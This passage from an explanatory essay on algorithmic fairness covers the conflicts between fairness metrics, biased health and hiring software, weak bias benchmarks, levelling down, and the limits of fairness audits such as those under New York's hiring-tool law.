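Both groups have the same *r* and *v*, and the first two terms multiply to 0.2. The last term is 1 for group 1 and 0.25 for group 2, which gives 20 per cent and 5 per cent. If *p* differs between the groups but *r* and *v* do not, these percentages can be equal only if the software never selects an unqualified person or never selects a qualified one. Chouldechova demonstrated this conflict in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) for tools that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend.

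Suppose the company lowers the bar for group 2 until the software selects 20 per cent of the group's unqualified people too, or 16 of the 80. Even if the software also selects all 20 qualified people, only 20 of the 36 it selects are qualified, so the predictive value for group 2 falls from 80 per cent to 56 per cent at best.

### Why no scoring method escapes

Many tools give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) define three fairness conditions for these probabilities. Calibration within groups means, for example, that about 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 in each group are qualified. Balance for the positive class means that qualified people have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class is the same condition for unqualified people.

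The applicants above can show why the conditions clash. Let *x* be the average score of qualified people and *y* the average score of unqualified people. The two balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of qualified people in it, so

group 1: 50*x* + 50*y* = 50

group 2: 20*x* + 80*y* = 20.

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the software predicts perfectly who is qualified. If both groups had the same number of qualified people, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that these are the only two cases in which all three conditions hold. They also prove that software can nearly satisfy the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups are nearly alike. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it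 also applies to human judges.

It also explains a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants were more likely than White defendants to get a risk score that was too high, and White defendants were more likely to get one that was too low. The tool's defenders replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that both sides could be right, because the critics had shown a failure of balance and the defenders had shown calibration.

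### Whom each definition favours

Demographic parity favours the group with fewer qualified members when people want to be selected. If the company splits its 70 interviews equally, each group gets 35. Even if the company knows exactly who is qualified, at least 15 unqualified people from group 2 then get an interview and at least 15 qualified people from group 1 don't. That is hard to justify to the people from group 1 if "qualified" means able to do the job, but easier if it means having a degree that group 2 had less chance of getting.

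Equal predictive value helps the employer, who can trust a selection equally whichever group the applicant comes from. It also helps people from group 2 who are selected, because nobody has reason to suspect that the software held them to a lower standard. It does little for qualified people whom the software rejects, who are better protected by equal rates of wrong rejection.

When selection is a punishment, equal rates of wrong selection matter most. If "qualified" in the table means "would be arrested again" and "selected" means "detained", the tool is equally reliable for both groups, but the court using it detains 20 per cent of the people in group 1 who would not have been arrested again, against 5 per cent in group 2. Chouldechova points out that unbalanced error rates like these can lead to worse treatment of one group.

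Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one definition over another. A sensible rule is to compare groups on the mistake that most harms the person being scored. If hiring software rejects half of the qualified people in one group and a fifth in the other, the company can't use the theorem as an excuse, because it could equalise that rate by giving up something else. Whatever definition it uses for race and for gender, it also has to check combinations of the two, because of the fairness gerrymandering described earlier.

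All these formulas depend on knowing who is qualified or who will reoffend. But COMPAS's developers and critics could observe only arrests. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, the group's measured rate of reoffending is too high, and a perfectly calibrated score reproduces the error.

### A good formula with the wrong target

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how much damage the wrong target can do. It examined commercial software used in American health care to pick out patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital, which automatically put forward anyone whose score from the software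 was in the top 3 per cent.

At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient generally had to be sicker to get the same score. The software's makers had trained it to predict how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care they would need. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. In the hospital's records, Black patients had 58 per cent more active chronic illnesses on average, but cost only 12 per cent more. They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits, as one would expect of people who have trouble getting routine care.

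An auditor could easily have missed this by testing calibration against cost, which would have seemed reasonable because the software predicted cost. Demographic parity would have been even more misleading. Black patients were 12 per cent of the patients and 18 per cent of those in the programme, which looks generous if one ignores how sick they were. Obermeyer and colleagues instead checked calibration against patients' actual health, because the hospital was using the scores to find people with complex health needs.

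They calculated that correcting the bias would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 per cent to 46.5 per cent. The exact figure depends on one hospital's patients and on a count of diagnosed illnesses. Diagnosis is also an imperfect measure of health, because doctors can't record an illness in someone they never see. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true bias was larger.

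The study also supports the case for testing. The hospital and its patients could not have noticed the problem from individual scores. The researchers found it only because they had the software's predictions, the data behind them and the patients' later records, a combination outsiders rarely get.

### Stereotypes in pairs of sentences

Need is hard to measure, but at least doctors broadly agree on what it is. Stereotyping is worse in this respect. One common way to test a language model for it uses pairs of sentences that are supposed to be identical except for the group they mention. The evaluator checks which sentence the model treats as more probable, then calculates

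stereotype score = pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype / all pairs.

A score of 50 per cent is supposed to mean that the model has no preference. In 2021 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four benchmarks of paired sentences in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, and their list of faults is still a useful warning. Truong and colleagues cite it for typing errors, missing words, pairs that differ in several ways at once, and comparisons between groups or attributes that don't belong together. The following pair is invented, but it has several of these problems:

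> The Ethiopian family had no clean water.
>
> The Norwegian families had no cleen water.

A model will probably prefer the first sentence because the second has a spelling mistake. Changing "family" to "families" may also affect the result. A more serious problem would remain after correcting both, because lack of clean water is more common in Ethiopia than in Norway. The benchmark counts a preference for the first sentence as a stereotype whether the model has learned a prejudice against Ethiopians or has learned this fact.

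An average score of 50 per cent, which counts as perfect, can hide strong biases. A model would get it by preferring every stereotype about Muslims and rejecting every stereotype about Christians, if the test had equal numbers of each. A program that picked sentences at random would also average 50 per cent. Scores vary by chance as well. On 200 pairs, a model with no preference at all would score between 43 and 57 per cent about 19 times in 20, so a change from 55 to 51 may not reflect any real improvement.

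Few benchmark makers check for this. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16 per cent of the 445 language-model benchmarks included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. The reviewers started from more than 46,000 papers at leading conferences, and 29 experts assessed those that qualified. About 78 per cent of the benchmarks had a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-life tasks, and more than a quarter relied at least partly on convenient data.

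The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, so it doesn't show that fairness tests are worse than other benchmarks. Its figures are also approximate. A language model did part of the initial screening, most papers had only one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without academic review. Even so, errors of a few percentage points would hardly change its overall findings.

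Desai and colleagues found a related problem when they compared bias benchmarks. Models' rankings on one benchmark's gender questions were more like their rankings on its race questions than their rankings on another benchmark's gender questions. The rankings seem to depend more on how the questions are built than on whom they concern. When a company reports low racial bias on one benchmark, its model may therefore only be good at that style of question.

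### Defining unfairness in open-ended text

A chatbot usually doesn't select or reject anyone, so the formulas for hiring don't apply directly. The same prompt can produce different answers, and it may be unclear who gains or loses from them. Some evaluators count how often a model writes "he" rather than "she" near "engineer". Others change "she" to "he" in a prompt and use a second model to compare the answers, or search the output for words on a list of offensive terms. Each method is easy to automate, but a word search, for instance, may flag a slur quoted in a history answer as if it were an insult.

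Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators settle three things before choosing among such methods. They should decide which harm or benefit is at stake, which facts about a person are morally arbitrary and so shouldn't affect it, and which facts are morally decisive and may justify a difference. Using a principle from political philosophy called Fair Equality of Chances, they express fairness as

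*F*(*b* | *s*, *d*) = *F*(*b* | *s*′, *d*).

Here *F* is the distribution of the harm or benefit *b*, *s* and *s*′ are two sets of arbitrary facts, and *d* is the set of decisive facts. For a chatbot that comments on school essays, the benefit might be useful advice, the arbitrary fact a pupil's dialect, and the decisive fact the pupil's year group. The chatbot is fair if pupils in the same year get equally useful advice whatever their dialect.

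This makes disagreements easier to see, including the earlier ones about hiring. Demographic parity treats no factor as decisive, while equal error rates treat a person's actual qualification as decisive. Deciding what goes into *d* is difficult. Truong and colleagues' examples of decisive factors include literacy and whether someone pays for a subscription. But poor schooling can cause low literacy, and poorer groups are less likely to pay. An evaluator who puts both in *d* could call a chatbot fair even though it gives its worst advice to the people who most need good advice. Truong and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't settle such questions. But evaluators who use it must at least answer them openly, which is better than adopting the answer implied by the most convenient benchmark.

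### Equality by making people worse off

Developers can close a gap between groups by making the software worse for the group that was doing better. Philosophers call this levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that common fairness methods routinely do this.

The main example is imaginary software that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among White patients. The developer can first set the software to flag more Black patients whose risk is uncertain, which causes some unnecessary scans but catches more cancers. Eventually, flagging more patients would cause too many false alarms. The developer can still shrink the gap by changing some White patients from high risk to low risk. The example's percentages are invented to show the effect.

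| | Future cancers flagged, White patients | Future cancers flagged, Black patients | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original software | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| After flagging more Black patients | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| After also flagging fewer White patients | 80% | 80% | 0 |

After the last change, the product fails to flag another 10 of every 100 White patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient benefits. An evaluator who ranks products by the gap would still put this version first.

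This can happen without any developer intending it. A formula such as equal error rates requires only that two numbers match, at any level. Developers then look for the most accurate software that meets the requirement. Changing a decision reduces accuracy only slightly when the software's prediction about the person was uncertain, and both groups contain such people. Moving both groups towards the middle therefore loses less accuracy than raising one group all the way, which would mean overriding predictions that were more certain.

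Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples for two widely used fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the toolkit reached near-equality by improving results for one group and worsening them for the other. They concede that this doesn't prove levelling down, since the loss to one group might have been necessary for the other's gain. So they ran another test on a standard income dataset, in which the original software made favourable decisions about women much less often than about men. They raised the women's rate to the men's without changing the men's rate, though accuracy fell somewhat. They also cite an analysis of image-recognition software in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by finding fewer true cases, on average, in every group.

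Evaluators contribute to the problem when they publish only the difference between groups, because readers then can't tell who gained and who lost. In the *Saving Face* audit, for example, Clarifai had a small age gap but performed poorly for everyone. Publishing each group's own rate takes no extra work and lets readers see levelling down.

### When levelling down might be right

A strict egalitarian, who thinks equality is good in itself regardless of its effect on people, could accept the last row of the table. Few philosophers hold that view on its own, because it implies that a world in which everyone is equally ill is in some way better than one in which only some people are ill. Mittelstadt and colleagues give more weight to cases in which taking something from one group serves a further purpose.

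One such purpose is removing an advantage that a group should never have had. American colleges have often spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's, and most couldn't afford to spend that much on everyone, so some reduction for the men is reasonable. The same goes for anything scarce. If there are 70 interviews, giving more to one group means giving fewer to the other. This isn't levelling down in Mittelstadt and colleagues' sense, because one person gains what another loses. Correct cancer warnings are different, because warning one patient doesn't leave fewer warnings for others.

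Levelling down can also be a protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while a court considered whether same-sex couples could marry. Gay and lesbian residents understood this as support for their cause. A developer could similarly hold back a product's performance for its biggest group of customers until the product works for everyone. That would be deliberate and temporary, whereas a fairness toolkit that lowers White patients' results does so permanently and possibly without anyone noticing.

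Levelling down can also express contempt. When a court told the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the US Supreme Court allowed this in 1971. The closure applied equally to everyone, but it showed Black residents that the city would rather have no pools than share them. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down can similarly stigmatise the people it is supposed to help. That is plausible when the public knows why a service got worse. It is less likely when a toolkit adjusts a threshold without the public noticing, though any cancers missed as a result are still a serious harm.

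Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, a floor the software must reach for every group. With a floor of 80 per cent, the second row of the cancer table passes and there is no reason to go on to the third. One drawback is that catching more cancers means more false alarms, and in breast screening overtreatment has led to needless surgery. Someone also has to choose the number, and a low floor would let a company ignore a large gap above it. For example, software that found 99 per cent of cancers in one group and 80 per cent in another would pass. Evaluators can deal with that by reporting the gap as a warning sign and using the floor to decide whether a product is good enough.

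### Tests that penalise knowing about real differences

Some fairness tests reward a model for treating groups identically even when they really differ. DecodingTrust-Fair, for example, gives a model someone's age, education, race and gender, and asks whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. It scores the model by demographic parity, so a model that has learned that women and some ethnic groups earn less on average may score worse because it gives different answers for them. Desai and colleagues found that models that ranked higher on tests of knowledge tended to rank lower on this test. This relationship was stronger than the one between this test and other tests of bias, by 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.24). A low score would be a reasonable warning against using the model's predictions to grant loans, but a poor guide to how well it would answer a student's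 questions about pay inequality.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and finds that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. It connects this to mistakes by Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis and suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China, and by Anthropic's Claude, which said that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women.

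They built eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the right answer depends on the group, and in the other half it doesn't. In one question, simplified here, a clothing shop bans anything worn on the head, and the model must choose which item the shop can refuse to let an interviewee wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The model should answer that the shop can refuse the cap but not the hijab, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religion.

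Wang and colleagues calculate two scores. Let *A* be the number of correct answers to the 1,000 questions in which the groups differ, and *W* the number of times the model picks out a group in the 1,000 questions in which it shouldn't. Then

difference awareness = *A* / 1,000

contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *W*).

A model that always answers "no difference" has a difference awareness of 0. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, has a difference awareness of 1 but a contextual awareness of only 0.5. Contextual awareness is meant to detect models that pick a group even when there is no difference.

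The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o looked fairest on existing benchmarks, with scores between 0.95 and 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models were better at contextual awareness but no better at difference awareness. These models are old now, so their scores are weak evidence about current products. The finding about the older benchmarks is less dated because it concerns what earns a high score on them.

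Wang and colleagues tested four instructions to be unbiased, all from earlier research, on three of the larger models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Someone investigating discrimination would then get a false answer because the developer had tried to prevent discrimination. Questions about asylum were an exception. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instruction made models more likely to accept one group's claim where they would otherwise have rejected both.

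### Who decides which differences count

Critics can reasonably object to part of the answer key. Four of the eight benchmarks test facts, such as which of two countries had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010. The other four test values. One includes the question of whether there should be a greater effort to bring Black or White Americans into jobs such as management analyst, and its answer key lists "Black Americans" as correct. Many people oppose affirmative action, so the answer "neither" reflects a different political position and isn't necessarily a factual error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may want other values, and they advise users to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose and not to average all eight. That is good advice, and anyone who publishes a result should also say whether it comes from questions about facts or about values.

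A second objection is that encouraging models to notice group differences could bring back the stereotyping that earlier benchmarks were meant to reduce. Wang and colleagues share this worry, warning that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination and makes differences look fixed. Their results give the objection some support, since telling models to pay more attention to differences improved difference awareness but worsened contextual awareness. A company whose model can't tell when different treatment is appropriate may be right to prefer identical treatment for decisions about loans or jobs, where noticing someone's race is likely to do more harm than good. The same policy is much harder to defend for a model that answers questions about law, history or medicine.

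The new benchmarks have ordinary weaknesses too. They use multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not predict how it writes a reference or advises a patient. Half of them are explicitly about the United States, and the law questions come from 66 situations that the researchers collected by hand and reworded many times. The researchers also didn't break down the scores by race, gender and religion.

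## What a passed fairness audit does and does not show

Customers and regulators mostly come across fairness scores in audit reports. A good report sounds harmless, but it may leave some people worse off. The argument for this has four premises:

1. An audit checks a system on some groups and some tasks, at one moment.
2. Buyers and the public read a pass as approval of the whole system.
3. Approval leads to wider use.
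4. Wider use harms people whom the audit missed.

The first premise is true of any test, so most of the disagreement is about how much audits miss and how people use the results. Audits have also done a lot of good, which has to be weighed against the argument.

### Companies that improved after an audit

The best evidence for audits comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall, the products classified 88 to 94 per cent of the faces correctly, a kind of figure a company could have cited as proof that its product was ready for sale. But they misclassified 21 to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

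The African parliaments' pictures were often of lower quality, which might have explained the gap. *Gender Shades* therefore gives separate results for South Africa, whose parliament had good, consistent photographs of people with a wide range of skin tones. In those photographs, Microsoft's system misclassified only darker-skinned women.

The auditors sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table shows the percentage of darker-skinned women whom each product misclassified.

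| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |

All three original companies had released new versions within seven months. They couldn't have trained their products on the test photographs, because the auditors had not yet shared them with anyone. Amazon and Kairos may also have been improving, but nobody had tested them in 2017, so we can't tell. Even so, the three original companies all made their largest improvements on the group that the audit had highlighted, which is probably not a coincidence.

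These companies improved because they failed in public, and a company that passes an audit has no such reason to change. Public pressure also applies only to the tasks that auditors measure, as the remaining age gaps in the CelebSET audit suggest.

### New York's hiring-tool law

New York City has made audits compulsory for one kind of product. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

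impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If the software recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines on employment discrimination, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Strictly speaking, nobody can pass or fail a New York audit, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.4 that publishes its audit on time has complied with the law. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains that employers need not take any specific action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

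The rules also allow large gaps in what the audit covers. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which in an audit of three million applicants could be a group of nearly 60,000 people. The auditor may also combine data from several employers, even if those employers used the software for different types of job. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave open whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole decision, including what managers do with the software's recommendations.

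An impact ratio can also miss unequal scores, because a system may select two groups equally often and still score one of them lower. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make decisions about people, therefore measures scores separately. A lower score would matter to an applicant if the employer later ranked everyone it had selected. *AgentFairBench* describes a pass as "necessary rather than sufficient" and warns that it doesn't clear a system for use.

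Many employers have published no audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only nineteen audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such software, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so an outsider can't tell a company with nothing to audit from one that is ignoring the rules.

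The city has done little to find out. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where DCWP had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

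### Fair overall, unfair job by job

An audit that combines different jobs can completely hide discrimination. Suppose a vendor's software screens 100 Black and 100 White applicants for warehouse jobs, and another 100 of each for finance jobs.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lowest impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75, for White applicants |
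| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67, for Black applicants |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1 |

An audit of the combined figures would find perfect equality, even though the software favours one race for each kind of job. This is the same problem as fairness gerrymandering, except that the hidden subgroup is defined by the job people applied for.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford study that news outlets reported in June 2026, found a milder version of this in real data. It used records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022, all screened by the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that were supposed to measure traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. The company trained its models to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in a role played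 from how random people in its database did. The models recommended applicants who played like the employees, and employers were likely to reject the rest.

Overall, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of applications from White applicants and 52.5 per cent of those from Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. That is above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found statistically significant ratios below 0.8 for Black applicants in 10.62 per cent of positions and for Asian applicants in 5.32 per cent.

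Those positions received 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74 per cent of those from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended people from these groups as often as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

When researchers test hundreds of positions, a few will look unfair by chance. The figures above correct for this. Without the correction, the share for Black applicants would be 17.6 per cent. The study is also limited because only about 40 per cent of applicants gave their race, and nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs. The data come from one vendor, so the results may not hold for others, such as those that screen CVs. A low ratio is a reason to investigate an employer, but it doesn't by itself prove that the employer broke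 the law.

Still, the result is worrying because pymetrics was trying to be fair. It aimed to remove bias from each model before using it, and it gave outside researchers its data and kept no power to veto what they published. Most vendors do neither. A company that wants to avoid bad publicity may decide after this study to keep its data private. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that risk and suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

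They also recommend that auditors calculate impact ratios for each position, which seems clearly right where there are enough applicants, but often there aren't. Following federal guidance, they left out positions where too few applicants had given their race, and could assess only 772 of 1,746 positions for Black applicants. An auditor could group similar jobs, but the groups would have to be narrow. When Bommasani and colleagues averaged over broad occupations, the averages hid nearly all of the problems.

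### When the model changes after the audit

An audit in New York is valid for a year, on the assumption that the software will behave much the same for that long. That assumption is doubtful if the software runs on a language model that the employer rents from a company such as OpenAI or Google, because the provider can change or withdraw the model at any time.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long the results of such an audit stay valid. Language models acted as an investor, reading a startup's pitch and deciding whether to invest and how much. Each comparison kept the pitch the same but varied the founder's university and the founder's name, which was chosen to suggest a gender and an origin. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, again a year later, and a third time five weeks after that, with 248,400 model calls in total.

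Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. In 2025 it offered more money to founders from elite universities, and more to founders with French names than to those with White American ones. In 2026, under the same model name and with the same prompt, the university effect shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations and the French-name effect fell from 0.30 to zero.

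Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured changed by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005), but none of them passed the strictest statistical test individually. It is therefore safer to say that the model's pattern of bias changed than that the model stopped favouring French names. The repeat after five weeks detected no change, which suggests that the model doesn't vary this much from one run to the next. But these results cover only one model, and the 2025 records don't include the version name that OpenAI's system would have returned with each answer.

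Replacing a model can move a bias to a different part of the decision. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at investment size would have thought the bias had shrunk.

The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs that used the same pitch, whichever company made the model. Finding a bias may therefore stay useful after the model is retired, though the measured size of the bias will be out of date. A passed audit is less durable because it depends on that size being small. Facchini doesn't claim that preferring elite universities is unfair, and chose to study this preference because it was large enough to track.

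Employers can't rely on providers to warn them when a model changes. Providers promise between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a model, and they can edit the documentation that contains these promises. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for one of the models in the study, although their policies promised six. On 8 October 2026 Google began answering requests for gemini-3.7-flash with a newer model under the old name. Facchini proposes that a change of model should trigger a new audit, and that every response should identify the version that produced it. Requiring an audit after each change would be better than setting an annual deadline, which may fall eleven months after the change.

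### Good parts, biased team

Auditors can also miss a bias by testing a single model when the product combines several. In some newer systems, several AI agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own, and then agree on a decision. This discussion may not correct the agents' individual biases, even though it can correct their individual mistakes.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested this on 120 real emergency cases. They gave teams of agents versions of each case that differed only in the patient's stated race, and asked for a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They tried five models, only one of them specifically medical, and four arrangements for which agents read whose answers. They ran each combination three times, for 60 runs in all. In 57 runs, triage was more urgent on average when patients were described as Black than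 when they were described as White. In the other three, there was no difference.

The gaps were small, at most 0.069 of a level, which is like moving seven patients in every 100 up by one level. The triage was about equally accurate for both versions. But the order in which doctors see patients matters, and in a crowded emergency department, moving one patient forward makes someone else wait longer.

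Wang and colleagues argue that existing audits can't catch this bias, because each decision looks reasonable to someone who reads only one version of the case. That is true of an auditor who checks records one at a time, but the individual models had the same bias before they joined a team, so an auditor could have found it by swapping the race labels in tests of any one model.

The better reason to audit the whole team is that its arrangement affected the size of the gap. For every model, at least one arrangement produced a team gap at least as large as the individual agents', and the worst arrangement differed between models. An auditor therefore couldn't have predicted a team's result from its members' results.

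Some obvious remedies failed. Telling the final step to be fair had no effect, and neither did removing race from its input, because the agents' earlier answers already reflected the patient's race. Asking each agent to correct its own bias widened the gap. The most successful approach was to give the agents in a team different versions of the same patient and let them discuss the case. This reduced the gap by 67 to 94 per cent where all the agents' views mixed in every round.

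### People and uses that audits leave out

Software that claims to detect AI-written text shows what can happen when a test leaves out the people most likely to suffer from errors. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of these essays as AI-written, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

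The likely reason is that the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors flagged only about 12 per cent of them, so students could reduce their risk of a false accusation by having AI revise their work.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of native speakers' essays and 61 per cent of non-native speakers'. If 95 of every 100 essays in a test are by native speakers, the detector will wrongly flag about four in 100 overall, which many schools would probably accept. The products in the 2023 study are old, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. A school considering a detector should ask how often the version it would use wrongly flags non-native speakers' essays.

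Auditors also concentrate on a few uses of AI. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) points out that prominent audits of language models' decisions have examined settings such as hiring and child protection, and that laws focus on particular uses too. This focus is sensible when budgets are limited, since a lost job matters more than a bad restaurant recommendation. But users may learn little from a model's good audit record about the everyday tasks they use it for.

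Published independent audits are scarce in Africa, Latin America and South Asia, even though people there use many of the same products. Audits that do include them may not record the relevant social groups. At least 6.5 per cent of the applicants in the pymetrics data, more than 200,000 people, lived in India, but the form listed American racial categories. If the software disadvantaged people from lower castes, neither pymetrics nor the researchers could have detected it. In *Gender Shades*, more than half of the faces belonged to members of African parliaments, but the products came from American and Chinese companies, and the auditors worked in the United States.

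### Does a pass do harm?

The evidence strongly supports the first premise, that audits miss things. The second premise, that people read a pass as approval, is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) writes that most companies that screen applicants with AI have asked for an audit, received a report that the tool passed, and "moved on". Dunham doesn't cite a survey, and the small number of published audits in New York suggests that many employers never asked for an audit.

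The third premise is the weakest. More than 90 per cent of American employers already used software to rank or filter applicants in 2021, according to research that Bommasani and colleagues cite. New York began enforcing its law only in 2023, so good audit results can hardly have caused that adoption. Vendors do advertise audits, presumably because they help sales, but no study seems to compare how widely employers adopt a tool with and without an audit.

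The fourth premise also needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Pymetrics' software harmed the Black applicants it rejected if they would have got an interview without it. An audit harmed them only if, without that audit, the software would have been properly checked or not used. If employers would have bought the same product without any audit, a reassuring report made no difference to those applicants.

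A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. A pass can do harm without increasing use of the software if it replaces other checks. An employer that would have compared interview rates for its own finance jobs may skip the comparison once it has the vendor's report. A manager may dismiss a rejected applicant's complaint because an independent auditor has approved the software. In such cases the applicant is worse off than without the audit. How often this happens is unknown.

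If approval does increase use, the same people may also be rejected repeatedly. In the pymetrics data, 42 models screened applicants for more than one employer, so someone rejected by a model at one company would get the same score at another company that used it. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendation for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. By contrast, when researchers in an earlier experiment sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, repeated rejections were about as common as chance would predict. An audit of one employer can't detect repeated rejections because it doesn't include applicants' results at other companies.

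### Asking who chose the goal

Even a complete and current audit may take the system's purpose for granted. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, use the health-cost algorithm as their main example, because its fault lay in the choice of what to predict. They worry that an audit can make such a choice look like a neutral technical matter. They propose that auditors also answer four questions, which they call a power test:

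- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contract?
- Who gets the benefits, and who bears the cost of errors?
- Who can challenge a decision and get it corrected?

The first question would have been useful at pymetrics, where employers chose which of their current employees the software would treat as examples of good workers. If a company had mostly promoted people who resembled their managers, the software might have learned to prefer similar candidates. An impact ratio would show whether its recommendations were unequal by race or sex, but wouldn't prompt anyone to ask whether the chosen employees were good examples.

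New York's hiring-tool law has a gap on the fourth question, because it doesn't entitle anyone to have a person reconsider the software's score. Employers must tell applicants that they use such software, and an applicant who suspects discrimination can complain to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

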